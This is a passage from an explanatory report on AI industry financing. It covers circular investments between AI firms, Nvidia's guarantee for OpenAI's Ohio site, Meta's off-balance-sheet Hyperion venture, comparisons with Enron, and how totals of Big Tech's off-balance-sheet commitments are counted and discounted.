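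### How much AI investment overlaps with sales

The famous deals may not be typical. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, tries to measure how much investment and supplier relationships overlap across the industry. The researchers started with 1,246 AI companies, from chip makers to app developers. They took investment deals from the PitchBook database and supplier relationships from FactSet, then checked for missing links by hand. They found 972 pairs in which one company had invested in the other between 2021 and 2025.

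A pair counted as circular if the two companies also traded with each other at any time in those five years. The investor could be the supplier, the customer or both. In 64 percent of cases, the investor supplied the company it invested in.

| Measure, 2021 to 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI companies' investment deals that went to other AI companies, by value | 28.7% |
| Investment in AI companies that came through deals with other AI companies, by value | 55.2% |
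| Deals between AI companies that overlapped with a trading relationship, by number | 16.1% |
| Deals between AI companies that overlapped with a trading relationship, by value | 46.4% |

Most deals between AI companies involved no trade between investor and target, but the deals that did were much larger. Deals with AI investors accounted for 55.2 percent of the money invested in AI companies, and 46.4 percent of that money came through deals that overlapped with trade. Roughly a quarter of all the money invested in AI companies therefore came through circular deals in this broad sense.

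That one-quarter share does not measure fake revenue or money that returned to suppliers. Frost and colleagues could see the total value of a funding round but not each investor's part, so if a cloud company puts $5 into a startup's $100 round and also sells it computing, the whole $100 counts as circular. The definition also ignores the size of a sale, so a small software subscription would link a startup to an investor just as a billion-dollar chip order would. On the other hand, the data stop at 2025, before Nvidia's largest purchases.

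Frost and colleagues also give an ordinary economic reason for the overlap. A supplier can see how much a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing, so it may judge the customer better than an outside lender could. Customers may want a secure supply of something scarce. But Frost and colleagues warn that the same arrangements make the industry less transparent and create risks for the wider economy. Lucent also had this kind of information about its customers, but its managers ignored it.

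### The case against the deals, and the defense

The best-known critic is Jim Chanos, an investor who bet against Enron before it collapsed. The Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar and the bank analyst Christopher Whalen have also criticized the financing. The economics writer Noah Smith has defended the deals as a form of vendor financing, and Nvidia defended them in its November 2025 memo to analysts. The two sides disagree about several separate claims, some of which have better evidence than others.

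Critics say that the customers could not afford the chips on their own. Chanos has accused Nvidia of investing in unprofitable companies so that they will order its chips. This fairly describes some customers, but not most of Nvidia's sales. In the quarter to July 2026, $48.7 billion of its $89.0 billion of data center revenue came from hyperscalers, which have large businesses of their own, though some of the computing they buy is for the labs. Nvidia argued in its memo that the companies it invests in get most of their money from others, and the terms of the Anthropic deals are consistent with that. Nvidia also says it offers its longest payment terms, from 90 days up to a year, only to customers with strong credit ratings, whereas Lucent lent to carriers that banks would not finance.

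A second claim is that the customers would have bought less without the money. When AMD announced its warrant, Chanos asked why sellers kept subsidizing buyers if demand for computing was supposed to be unlimited. If chips are scarce, a chip maker that turns one lab away can sell the same chips to another buyer for cash, so investing in the lab adds nothing to its revenue. But then the chip maker has little reason to invest in order to increase sales.

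Competition between suppliers is another possible reason for these deals. AMD wanted a large customer that had mostly used Nvidia's chips. In return for the $105 billion guarantee, the data center site will use Nvidia's AI systems exclusively, with limited exceptions, much as Winstar had to buy most of its equipment from Lucent. Suppliers are paying to win orders, but the published accounts don't show whether they are competing for strong demand or propping up weak demand.

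Nvidia's argument that its investments are small has weakened. Its memo said that its strategic investments came to about 3 percent of revenue in the first nine months of that financial year, which was a strong reply at the time. In the six months to July 2026, its share purchases came to 24 percent of revenue. The share of revenue that Nvidia funded itself could be lower, since some of the money went to companies that are not customers, and customers can spend it on salaries or buildings. It could also be higher, because a neocloud with $10 of new capital from Nvidia may be able to borrow another $30 and spend that on chips too.

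Critics also warn that the investments and the sales will fail together. This is hard to dispute, because a lab that goes bankrupt stops buying chips and its shares become worthless. Defenders can argue that Nvidia would survive. If all $99 billion of its holdings became worthless, it would lose less than the $117 billion of operating profit it made in six months. Lucent was burning cash when its customers failed, while Nvidia is generating a lot of cash.

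A fall in orders may be a bigger risk to Nvidia than losses on its shareholdings. Unpaid customer debts caused only a small part of Lucent's losses, and the collapse in orders did more harm. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion of revenue for the quarter to October 2026, more than all its holdings were worth in July. If its sales halved, that would cost it more in a year than writing off all its holdings.

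### What investors can see

The critics' most serious claim is that investors cannot tell how much of this is going on. The Bank for International Settlements agreed with them about disclosure in its annual report of June 2026, which found that the terms of such deals are "typically poorly disclosed" and that there is a risk of borrowers pledging the same asset several times (Fortune, 2026). If a neocloud promises the same chips to two lenders, each may think its loan is safe even though there is not enough collateral for both. The bank described this as a danger and did not identify a company that had done it. Its criticism covered stakes in AI labs and neoclouds as well as long leases on data centers (The Next Web, 2026).

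Nvidia publishes its total holdings, its promised investments and its agreements to take unsold capacity, so a reader can do the sums above from one quarterly report. But the note on future investments groups the recipients by type, and many of them are private companies that publish no accounts. Without figures for each company, a reader can't work out how much revenue comes from customers that Nvidia partly owns, which is the number that would do most to settle the argument.

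On the public evidence, the main deals are clearly disclosed but risky, with some room for aggressive accounting in how suppliers value private shares. Round-tripping is a poor description of these deals because the customers receive real chips or computing and use them. The judgment would change if documents showed that a supplier had knowingly overpaid for shares to raise its revenue, or had made side promises that its accountants did not know about. Side promises of that kind turned Lucent's ordinary sales into an SEC case, and they came out only after an investigation.

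The New York Times reported on November 21, 2026 that the SEC was examining Nvidia's accounting practices and that the inquiry was at an early stage, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, which had reported the inquiry earlier that week, could not establish its focus. Neither report connected it with circular deals. Nvidia faced other questions at the time. It had changed how it reports sales by country, which removed Singapore from the list, and US authorities had investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. Huang resigned in November over a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the company had reinstated him by November 25, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*.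 The SEC may close its inquiry without bringing charges.

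## Debt held in separate companies, and the guarantees behind it

Much of the debt behind new data centers does not appear on the balance sheets of the technology companies that will use them, because a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), owes it. The technology company rents the building and often promises to pay if the owner cannot recover its money. Critics call this "shadow borrowing" because lenders count on the technology company to repay the debt through rent or a guarantee. Enron also kept debt in separate entities whose loans it guaranteed.

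### Who has to consolidate

A company that deals with an SPV first has to decide whether the SPV is a variable interest entity (VIE). An SPV is usually a VIE if its shareholders have put in too little money for it to survive without further support, or if somebody else protects them from losses. An SPV that borrows most of its money with a guarantee from its tenant is normally a VIE. If an entity is not a VIE, the company with the majority of its votes generally consolidates it.

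A company must consolidate a VIE if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
2. It has to absorb losses, or has a right to gains, that could be significant to the entity.

Accountants call that company the primary beneficiary. A VIE has at most one, and may have none if, for example, unrelated partners must agree on every important decision.

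Suppose an SPV owns a $100 data center, funded by $90 of loans and $10 from shareholders. A technology company rents the building and guarantees $60 of the loans. An investment fund owns most of the shares and decides how to refinance the loans, when to sell, and how to replace the tenant if it leaves. The technology company could lose six times as much as the shareholders combined, but it does not consolidate the SPV if the fund's decisions matter most to the SPV's economic performance. Under the 2003 version of the rule, the technology company's share of the expected losses could have been enough by itself to require consolidation.

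The accounting therefore depends heavily on which activities matter most, and accountants can disagree about that. Before a data center opens, its value depends on finishing it on time and within budget. Afterwards, it depends more on keeping or replacing a tenant.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperion is a data center campus of about 2 gigawatts that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta owned all of it until 2025, when it sold 80 percent to funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) called Beignet sold $27 billion of bonds at 6.58 percent interest to pay for the project. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the whole investment at about $30 billion, so debt covers roughly 90 percent.

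That $30 billion probably doesn't include the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's standard costs, the buildings and power supply for 2 gigawatts would cost about $26 billion, and the computing equipment another $56 billion.

Meta has agreed to rent the campus for up to five consecutive four-year terms, from 2029 to 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal date it can give up all or part of the campus, which Meta called "long-term strategic flexibility" when it announced the venture. Bondholders waiting until 2049 for their money would not normally rely on a four-year lease, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves during that time, the owner puts the property up for sale, and Meta pays the difference, up to a cap, if the price is below an agreed minimum.

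This example of the guarantee uses a $100 campus, with invented figures for the minimum and the cap. The owner borrowed $90, and rent has reduced the loan to $80 by the first renewal date, when Meta decides to leave. The agreed minimum is also $80, and Meta cannot owe more than $50.

| The campus sells for | Meta pays | Result for lenders and shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| $95 | $0 | Lenders get back all $80, and shareholders share $15 |
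| $80 | $0 | Lenders get back all $80, and shareholders get nothing |
| $50 | $30 | Lenders get back all $80, and shareholders get nothing |
| $20 | $50 | Lenders get $70 and lose $10, and shareholders get nothing |

Meta owes nothing under the guarantee if the campus sells for at least the minimum price. If Meta leaves and the campus sells for $50, Meta owes $30. If another four years of rent would cost $40, leaving saves Meta only $10, and it has to find another place for its computers. Meta therefore has little reason to leave when the campus has lost much of its value, and lenders can expect either rent or a guarantee payment.

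That is why lenders treated the bonds almost as if Meta had issued them. The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave them an A+, one notch below Meta itself.

### Must one of the two become a liability?

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta's accounts understate what it owes. Meta records neither the future rent nor the guarantee as a liability, although "one of these two liabilities is certain to materialize".

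For the first four years that is close to true. Meta has signed the lease and will owe rent once the campus is ready. Under GAAP, a tenant records a lease only when it can start using the property, so the liability should appear on Meta's balance sheet around 2029.

After that, there are three possible outcomes at each renewal date. Meta may renew and owe more rent. It may leave and have to pay because the campus sells for less than the minimum. Or it may leave and owe nothing because the campus sells for at least the minimum, so further payment is not certain. But the third outcome requires another company to want the campus at a good price when Meta gives it up. That could happen if Meta's plans changed while the rest of the industry was still growing. In a slump, Meta's reasons for leaving would also lower the price.

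GAAP tests each liability separately. A tenant counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is reasonably certain to renew, and it counts a residual value guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. Suppose Meta has a 60 percent chance of renewing and, if it leaves, a 70 percent chance of facing a shortfall. It then has a 28 percent chance of owing a guarantee payment (70 percent of 40 percent) and a 12 percent chance of owing nothing. Neither 60 nor 28 percent would normally be high enough to record a liability, so Meta's balance sheet would include neither, even though there is an 88 percent chance that it will owe one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh's argument therefore holds in a weaker form, in which each judgment can be reasonable by itself but the two together leave out an obligation that is very likely to arise.

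Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the bonds' interest rate is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the bonds' life. The venture passes that cost on to Meta in the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this because heavy debts and building costs could damage its credit rating and, above all, its share price, since investors value Meta more like a software company than an owner of infrastructure.

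Meta's explanation that the deal gives it flexibility is convincing if the alternative was a 20-year lease, but less so if the alternative was borrowing to own the campus, because an owner can also sell a building it no longer needs. Compared with owning the campus, Meta has passed on to others the losses beyond the cap and most of the risk to the equity, but has given up most of any gain.

### Why Meta leaves the venture out

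Meta does not consolidate Hyperion. Its 20 percent stake and the guarantee expose it to significant gains and losses, so it has to justify this under the first condition, by arguing that somebody else directs the activities that matter most.

There is a reasonable argument for Meta's accounting treatment. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent and have put in billions of dollars. Over a building's long life, the most important decisions may be how to finance it, when to sell it and whom to lease it to after Meta leaves. Choosing whether to renew a lease is an ordinary right of a tenant. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, approved the 2025 accounts, so it accepted that GAAP allows this treatment, though GAAP might also allow others.

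The opposite argument is also reasonable. Meta is the only tenant and also provides construction and property management services to the venture. Its decision to stay or leave will determine nearly all of the campus's income. If the campus's value depends mostly on finishing it and keeping Meta there, Meta directs the activities that matter most.

Hyperion's accounting is best classed as aggressive but permitted. Meta's judgments about control, renewal and the guarantee all keep debt off its balance sheet, but it has disclosed the lease terms and the guarantee, and the size of the bond sale is public, so an analyst who disagrees with those judgments can add the $27 billion to Meta's debt. The classification would change if Meta had privately promised Blue Owl or the bondholders that it would renew all five leases. Meta would then have a 20-year lease, and its statements about flexibility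 would be false.

### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's site in Ohio

Meta guaranteed the value of a campus that it will use itself, but in August 2026 Nvidia gave a guarantee for a customer, OpenAI. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Because OpenAI has no credit rating, Nvidia agreed to support the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to Nvidia (2026).

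Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives the main terms:

- **Size.** Nvidia's total obligation has a cap of $105 billion. It covers defined portions of OpenAI's rent and power payments, not the full cost of the site.
- **Start.** SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases. The guarantee for each generally takes effect when its lease begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.
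- **Trigger.** Nvidia has to pay only after certain defaults by OpenAI.
- **Decline.** The amount should fall over the 20 years of each lease, as OpenAI pays its rent.
- **End.** The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating.

Nvidia pays only after OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, according to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). SB Energy must then try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell the site. Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

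Dina says this guarantees the buildings' value, not OpenAI's rent, but the 10-Q ties the amount to rent and power payments. The cap's size also suggests it covers more than construction. At Van Nieuwerburgh's standard costs, buildings and power for 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $55 billion, although this site may cost more. Rent over 20 years also has to cover interest and the owner's profit. In practice, the guarantee protects SB Energy and its lenders if OpenAI stops paying and nobody else will pay enough for the site.

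The amount at risk at any one time may never reach $105 billion. For example, if two phases have guarantees of $50 each that start five years apart and decline evenly over 20 years, the first guarantee will have fallen to $37.50 when the second starts, so the total will be $87.50, not $100. But a default would cost Nvidia the most early in the leases, when little rent has been paid.

Fortune (2026) reported that the cap was $145 billion lower than earlier reports had suggested. Fortune and Euronext both carried a statement in which Nvidia's Jensen Huang denied that the deal was circular financing and described it as a way to secure long-lasting infrastructure for Nvidia's chips. The more specific reason in the 10-Q is that younger cloud companies and AI labs want more computing but cannot get enough long-term financing. Both explanations can be true while the deal also helps a customer buy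 more from Nvidia than it could afford alone.

### What the $118 billion total means

By October 25, 2026, Nvidia's guarantees could have cost it as much as $118 billion, $9.5 billion more than the previous total, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio site still accounted for $105 billion, so the other guarantees had grown in one quarter from $3.5 billion, which covered cloud companies' data center leases, to about $13 billion.

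This total is the maximum possible payout, not an existing debt. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not yet paid anything under its guarantees. The fair value that a company records for a new guarantee is usually far below the maximum. If a guarantee could cost up to $100, but the chance of a default is 10 percent and the average payment after a default would be $40, its fair value is roughly $4. The company would record about $4 on its balance sheet and disclose the $100 maximum in the notes.

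The $4 is a fair estimate of the average cost, but a reader needs the $100 to judge whether the company could survive the worst case. Nvidia's $118 billion was equal to about half of its shareholders' equity at the end of July. But its operating profit in the previous six months was almost as large, and most of the guarantees will not take effect for years.

The $118 billion does not include about $20 billion of data center leases, mostly for around 15 years, that Nvidia had signed by July and expects to hand over to other companies. Nvidia is the tenant in these leases, so if nobody takes them over, it will owe the rent even if no customer has defaulted.

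### The $500 billion financing program

For its next, larger plan, Nvidia has lined up six investment firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. SPVs would own the data centers, buy the chips and rent computing to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The computing would serve as collateral for the debt, about a quarter of which Nvidia would reportedly guarantee.

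That description comes from *Nvidia's $500 Billion Deal Has an Enron Problem*, by Blake Oliver, who co-hosts The Accounting Podcast. Oliver objects to GAAP itself. He does not accuse Nvidia of fraud, and he points out that the plan is public. Under GAAP, Nvidia could guarantee a quarter of the debt and still leave the SPVs out of its accounts, because consolidation depends on who makes the main decisions as well as who bears the losses. Nvidia would record the chip sales immediately, while the SPVs carried the cost of the data centers and the debt.

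If a set of chips costs Nvidia $25 to make and Nvidia sells it to an SPV for $100, it reports $75 of profit at once. If Nvidia instead rented the chips out for $30 a year over five years, it would report $25 a year, after spreading the cost of making them over the five years but before the costs of running them. Selling brings the profit forward, and a guarantee leaves Nvidia with some of the risk it would have had as the owner.

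However, the SPV takes the chips and pays cash for them, and its investors bear most of the risk. A manufacturer can usually report a sale before its customer earns the money back. Oliver's argument is strongest if independent investors would not have financed the purchase had Nvidia not borne so much of the risk.

Nvidia's risk depends on which losses the 25 percent covers. Suppose an SPV defaults on $100 of debt and lenders recover $75. If Nvidia covers the first $25 of losses, it pays all $25 and the lenders lose nothing. If it covers a quarter of each dollar lost, it pays $6.25 and the lenders lose $18.75. Investors would need to know which arrangement applies. Under the first, lenders have much less reason to check whether the data center makes sense.

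Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief in August 2026 and its interim chief executive that November, acknowledged that some people would call this kind of support circular financing. "We're not making loans," she said, adding that independent investors assess each deal separately. Nvidia does not have to put up cash up front, which is an important difference from Lucent, whose loans used up its cash. But a supplier can lose as much on a guarantee as on a loan. If a customer repays nothing, the supplier loses $25 whether it lent that amount or guaranteed it.

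If all $500 billion were debt, a quarter of it would be $125 billion, more than all the guarantees Nvidia had disclosed by October. Investors can judge the program better once the SPVs start to borrow and Nvidia reports the terms.

### How similar are these deals to Enron's?

Oliver reports that Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, saw "shades of Enron" in the $500 billion plan and called it a sign of desperation. Burry has also increased his bets that the shares of major AI companies will fall, so he would profit if other investors agreed with him.

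The best argument for the comparison is that the motive and structure are similar. Enron used SPVs because open borrowing would have endangered its credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta was also protecting its rating and share price. Enron guaranteed Barclays' $240 million loan to Chewco and kept the debt off its balance sheet, as Meta does with Hyperion. Like Chewco, Hyperion's venture relies far more on debt than the company behind it does. Debt covers about 90 percent of the venture's cost, while Van Nieuwerburgh puts the debt ratio in Meta's own accounts at 25 percent. The chain of SPVs also makes it harder to trace who would bear the losses.

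The features that made Enron's vehicles fraudulent are mostly missing.

| Feature | Enron | Meta's Hyperion | Nvidia's Ohio guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside equity | Chewco's owners put in $125,000 of their own money, and cash from JEDI secured over half of the rest | Blue Owl's funds paid about $2.5 billion | Not settled when Nvidia signed; Nvidia itself is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy |
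| Side agreements | LJM2 had to receive $41 million before the first Raptor could hedge anything | None known | None known |
| Executives' personal gain | Fastow made at least $30 million | None known | None known |
| Backing by the company's own shares | The Raptors relied on Enron stock | None; Meta promises cash | None; Nvidia promises cash |
| Disclosure | Enron left out or misdescribed the most important terms | Meta announced the lease terms and the guarantee | Nvidia reported the cap, the trigger and the timing |

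Nvidia's deal comes closest to Enron's on outside equity. Euronext reported that the financing of the Ohio site was still undecided in August 2026, and that the equity might include money from selling SB Energy shares to the public and an investment by SoftBank, which has also invested in OpenAI. If most of the money came from Nvidia and SoftBank, the owner, the tenant and the guarantor would have overlapping financial interests, and the owner might not bargain as hard as an unrelated owner would. This would not be fraud if investors knew about the overlap, but the lease price would be weaker evidence of the site's value.

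No public evidence points to secret side agreements or personal gain in the AI companies' deals. This is only moderately reassuring, because outsiders could not see Enron's side deals until investigators obtained its documents. It is more reassuring that the AI companies' counterparties are large, independent institutions with money to lose, whereas LJM2 had recovered its investment before the first Raptor made a hedge.

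The Raptors, which Enron had backed with its own shares, ran out of money when its share price fell. Neither Meta nor Nvidia has backed its guarantee with its own shares. Meta would pay from its advertising business, which does not depend on the value of a campus in Louisiana. Nvidia's guarantee has a milder version of the Raptors' weakness, because Nvidia would pay from profits that come mainly from AI chips, and a slump that bankrupted OpenAI would probably reduce those profits too. But Nvidia's profits are so large that it could lose most of them and still pay, especially since the guarantee would come due in parts.

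The clearest difference is in disclosure. Rating agencies did not know how much Enron had borrowed through its prepays. Standard & Poor's rated the Hyperion bonds knowing what Meta had promised, and Moody's has warned that the big technology companies' reported lease commitments may understate their economic risk. Investors can still miss such obligations, because Meta and Nvidia describe them in notes and announcements instead of adding them to their reported debt, but they are not relying on a false account of who owes what.

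A fall in both Enron's credit rating and its share price could force early repayment of billions of dollars of its special-purpose vehicles' debt. Meta and Nvidia have described different triggers. Meta has to pay if it leaves the Hyperion campus and the campus sells for too little, and Nvidia has to pay if OpenAI defaults and SB Energy cannot recover enough from the site. A fall in either company's share price would not by itself require it to pay.

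## What the trillion-dollar totals of off-balance-sheet commitments count

Meta's and Nvidia's guarantees are a small part of what the large technology companies have promised to pay. Four organizations added up such promises in 2026, and their totals rose from under $1 trillion in February to more than $3 trillion in November. Much of the difference comes from what each organization included, though the promises also grew quickly.

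The rating agency Moody's counted only data center leases. Five hyperscalers had signed $969 billion of them by the end of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Of that, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun and so were not on the companies' balance sheets. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei added chips and servers that suppliers had not yet delivered (Yamada, 2026, *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*). In August the bank Morgan Stanley also included orders by the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). The Federal Reserve studied the same seven companies in its Financial Stability Report of November 13 and added guarantees, Lichtenberg reported.

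| Who counted | Companies | Date of the figures | What the total includes | Total | Discounted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | End of 2025 | Data center leases | $969 billion, of which $662 billion unrecorded | No |
| Nikkei | The same five | Latest quarter before late July 2026 | Leases not begun; undelivered chips and servers | $1.65 trillion, partly estimated | Probably not |
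| Morgan Stanley | The same five, Nvidia and Broadcom | Latest quarter before late August 2026 | $1.1 trillion of leases not begun; $1.7 trillion of orders | About $3 trillion | Probably not |
| Federal Reserve | The same seven | Mid-2026 | Over $1 trillion of leases not begun; over $2 trillion of contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion | No |

An undiscounted total adds a dollar due in 2046 to a dollar due next month as if they were worth the same. Nikkei and Morgan Stanley took their figures from company filings, which mostly give these commitments at face value, so their totals are probably undiscounted.

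Only the leases that have not yet begun can be compared fairly directly over time. For the five hyperscalers, they grew by about two-thirds in roughly half a year, from $662 billion at the end of 2025 to $1.1 trillion in Morgan Stanley's count. Purchase commitments may have grown faster. Axios puts Google's at $707 billion in the latest quarter, up from $72.5 billion in 2025.

Several other large totals overlap with these, so adding them would count some of the money twice. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports the Fed's estimates that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in the buildout and that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion. Some of the bank loans went to developers who will repay them with rent from leases already counted in the $3 trillion. Mark's *The Federal Reserve flags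 $3 trillion in AI commitments* (2026) cites a Bank of England figure above $4 trillion, which is larger because it includes recorded debt.

### What the companies have promised

| Promise | When the company records it | Can the company cancel? | Might it never pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease signed but not begun | When it can start using the building | Usually not during the fixed term | Yes, if the owner never delivers the building |
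| Order for chips, memory or networking equipment | On delivery | Sometimes, often for a fee | Yes, if the two sides renegotiate |
| Cloud or energy contract | As it uses the service | Usually not below an agreed minimum | Unlikely, unless the provider fails |
| Guarantee for another company | A small amount at the start, more if payment becomes probable | Usually not | Yes, if the other company keeps paying |

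When a lease begins, the tenant records a liability for the rent and an asset of about the same size for its right to use the building. The liability for an ordinary lease usually appears on its own line rather than as debt, so even a recorded lease can be missing from a company's reported borrowing.

The totals include only the rent that a tenant has already promised to pay. GlobeSt (2026) reports that hyperscalers often sign data center leases for five years, while terms of 10 to 15 years used to be normal. A five-year lease at $10 a year adds $50 to the total, but a tenant that stays for 20 years at the same rent will pay $200. Alphabet's fixed terms run from one to 25 years, according to MY-CPE, so two leases that add the same amount to the total can lead to very different amounts of future rent.

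Orders work differently. If a cloud company orders $100 of chips for delivery next year, it records nothing today. On delivery it records $100 of equipment and a $100 bill, which it normally pays within months. The order becomes capital expenditure, and adds long-term debt only if the company borrows to pay for it. If demand collapses, a chip maker that has ordered parts may have to record a loss before delivery, because GAAP requires one once the company expects to sell the parts for less than it agreed to pay.

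Adding up the seven companies' orders also counts some chips twice. If Microsoft orders $100 of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $25 of parts to make them, the total rises by $125, but only $25 goes to companies outside the group.

For accounting purposes, a cloud contract is a lease if the customer controls particular servers. If the provider can move the customer's work among its servers, the customer is buying a service and records the cost as it uses the service. Many of the largest cloud contracts are missing from the totals because the buyers are AI labs. For example, Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon is future revenue for Amazon, not one of Amazon's commitments.

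### Rebuilding the Federal Reserve's figure

The Fed published a chart and round numbers but no breakdown by company. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the total from each company's filing closest to June 30, the date of the Fed's latest data.

| Part | Amount | Share of total | Largest amounts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not begun | $1.14 trillion | 36% | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
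| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% | Alphabet, $707.0 billion; Nvidia, $279 billion |
| Guarantees and similar support | $115 billion | Just under 4% | Alphabet, $51.4 billion; Broadcom, $29 billion; Meta, $28 billion |
| Total | $3.18 trillion | | |

The rebuilt figures fit the Fed's round numbers. Leases come to more than $1 trillion, and contracts and guarantees to $2.04 trillion, just over the Fed's $2 trillion. The rebuilt figures match the Fed's chart less closely. Cape Fear Advisors read the chart's bars as about $1.0 trillion for leases and $3.07 trillion in all. The rebuilt total is about $110 billion higher, with leases about $140 billion higher and contracts and guarantees about $25 billion lower. The Fed did not explain exactly which contracts it counted, so outsiders cannot trace the difference. Morgan Stanley, working from similar filings, found $1.7 trillion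 of orders where Cape Fear Advisors found $1.93 trillion, which suggests that analysts disagree about what counts as an order.

Some of the inputs agree with other sources. Alphabet's $707 billion matches Morgan Stanley's number, Meta's $28 billion matches the guarantee that MY-CPE describes, and Nvidia's $3.5 billion matches the guarantees it reported in July. Alphabet's contracts include payments for content, which probably have little to do with data centers, so calling the whole $3 trillion "AI obligations" is an exaggeration.

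Alphabet had given the most support by mid-2026, more than Nvidia or Meta. Of its $51.4 billion, $43.8 billion is credit backstops for data center owners, which Cape Fear Advisors counted as guarantees to be cautious. Leaving out these backstops would reduce the share to 2.3 percent. Meta's $28 billion also fits poorly, because it covers the Hyperion campus, which Meta will use itself.

The rebuilt total leaves out Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio site because Nvidia signed it in August, too late to be included. Adding that guarantee, which is capped at $105 billion, raises the guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7 percent. If Nvidia's October total of $118 billion replaces its July figure and nothing else changes, the guarantees come to about $230 billion, still about 7 percent.

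Fed governor Michael Barr cited the report's estimate three days after it came out, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). He called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value", where "nominal" means undiscounted. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), his examples were energy contracts, long-term data center leases and guarantees of what assets will sell for, which fit the Fed's categories.

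Cape Fear Advisors explains "potential maximum" as a ceiling that a company pays only if something triggers it. That describes the guarantees, which are less than 4 percent of the rebuilt total. Microsoft, for example, will owe rent on its leases if the buildings are ready, whether or not any customer defaults. The low share of guarantees means that the seven companies are mostly buying things for themselves and will have to pay for most of them even if demand disappoints.

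The guarantees may also matter more than their share suggests. The Fed warned that these connections could cause losses for the largest companies in a downturn, when several weaker companies might fail and trigger guarantees at once. Landlords and suppliers would still expect to be paid.

### What a 20-year lease is worth today

Suppose a company signs a 20-year lease at $5 a year. Its undiscounted commitment is $100. To find the present value, an accountant asks how much money the company would need today, earning interest, to make every payment on time. At 6 percent interest, $5 due in one year is worth $5 ÷ 1.06, or $4.72. The payment due in ten years is worth $2.79, and the one due in 20 years is worth only $1.56. The sum of all 20 is:

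Present value = $5 × (1 − 1.06⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.06 = $5 × 11.47 ≈ $57

The company would record a liability of about $57 on the day the lease began. If the lease began three years from now, the promise would be worth about $48 today. The $57 would be about $62 at an interest rate of 5 percent and $53 at 7 percent.

Comparing the lease with a loan shows why the Fed called the undiscounted figures "not directly comparable" with debt. If the company borrowed $57 at 6 percent and repaid it in 20 yearly installments of $5, it would also pay $100 in all. Its balance sheet would show $57 of debt for the loan, but the lease would add $100 to the Fed's total.

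Discounting reduces the value of long leases the most. A five-year lease with the same $100 total would be worth $84 at the start, and $100 of chips due in a year is worth $94. If all $1.14 trillion of leases ran for 20 years with level rent, they would be worth about $650 billion when they began, compared with about $960 billion if they all ran for five. For most plausible mixes of terms, the value should lie between those figures, which makes these leases about as large as all the debt on the seven companies' balance sheets. Barr expected that debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, but EconoTimes reports that it had already done so by mid-year.

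### Is it "hidden debt"?

Nikkei called its $1.65 trillion "hidden debt", and other outlets went further. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, adds that the companies are using "the trick that toppled Enron". Udinmwen (2026) asked whether this was *The next Enron?*

Calling these commitments "debt" is partly right, because the companies have promised fixed payments over many years and missing them would have serious consequences. Developers and suppliers can also borrow against the promises "before the hyperscalers make any payments or recognize liabilities", according to Morgan Stanley, so some of the commitments support loans that other companies owe. The Fed concluded that the largest companies' exposure may be much larger than their recorded liabilities suggest, and a Moody's analyst told IFR that the accounting for Meta's Hyperion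 venture did not match its expected economics.

A company that has ordered chips has not received them yet and normally owes nothing for them if the supplier never delivers, whereas a borrower already has the money. Treating all the commitments as debt also ignores what the companies will get for them. A building can earn back its rent if it turns out to be useful. The possibility that nobody will need it is a risk of bad investment, not an outstanding loan.

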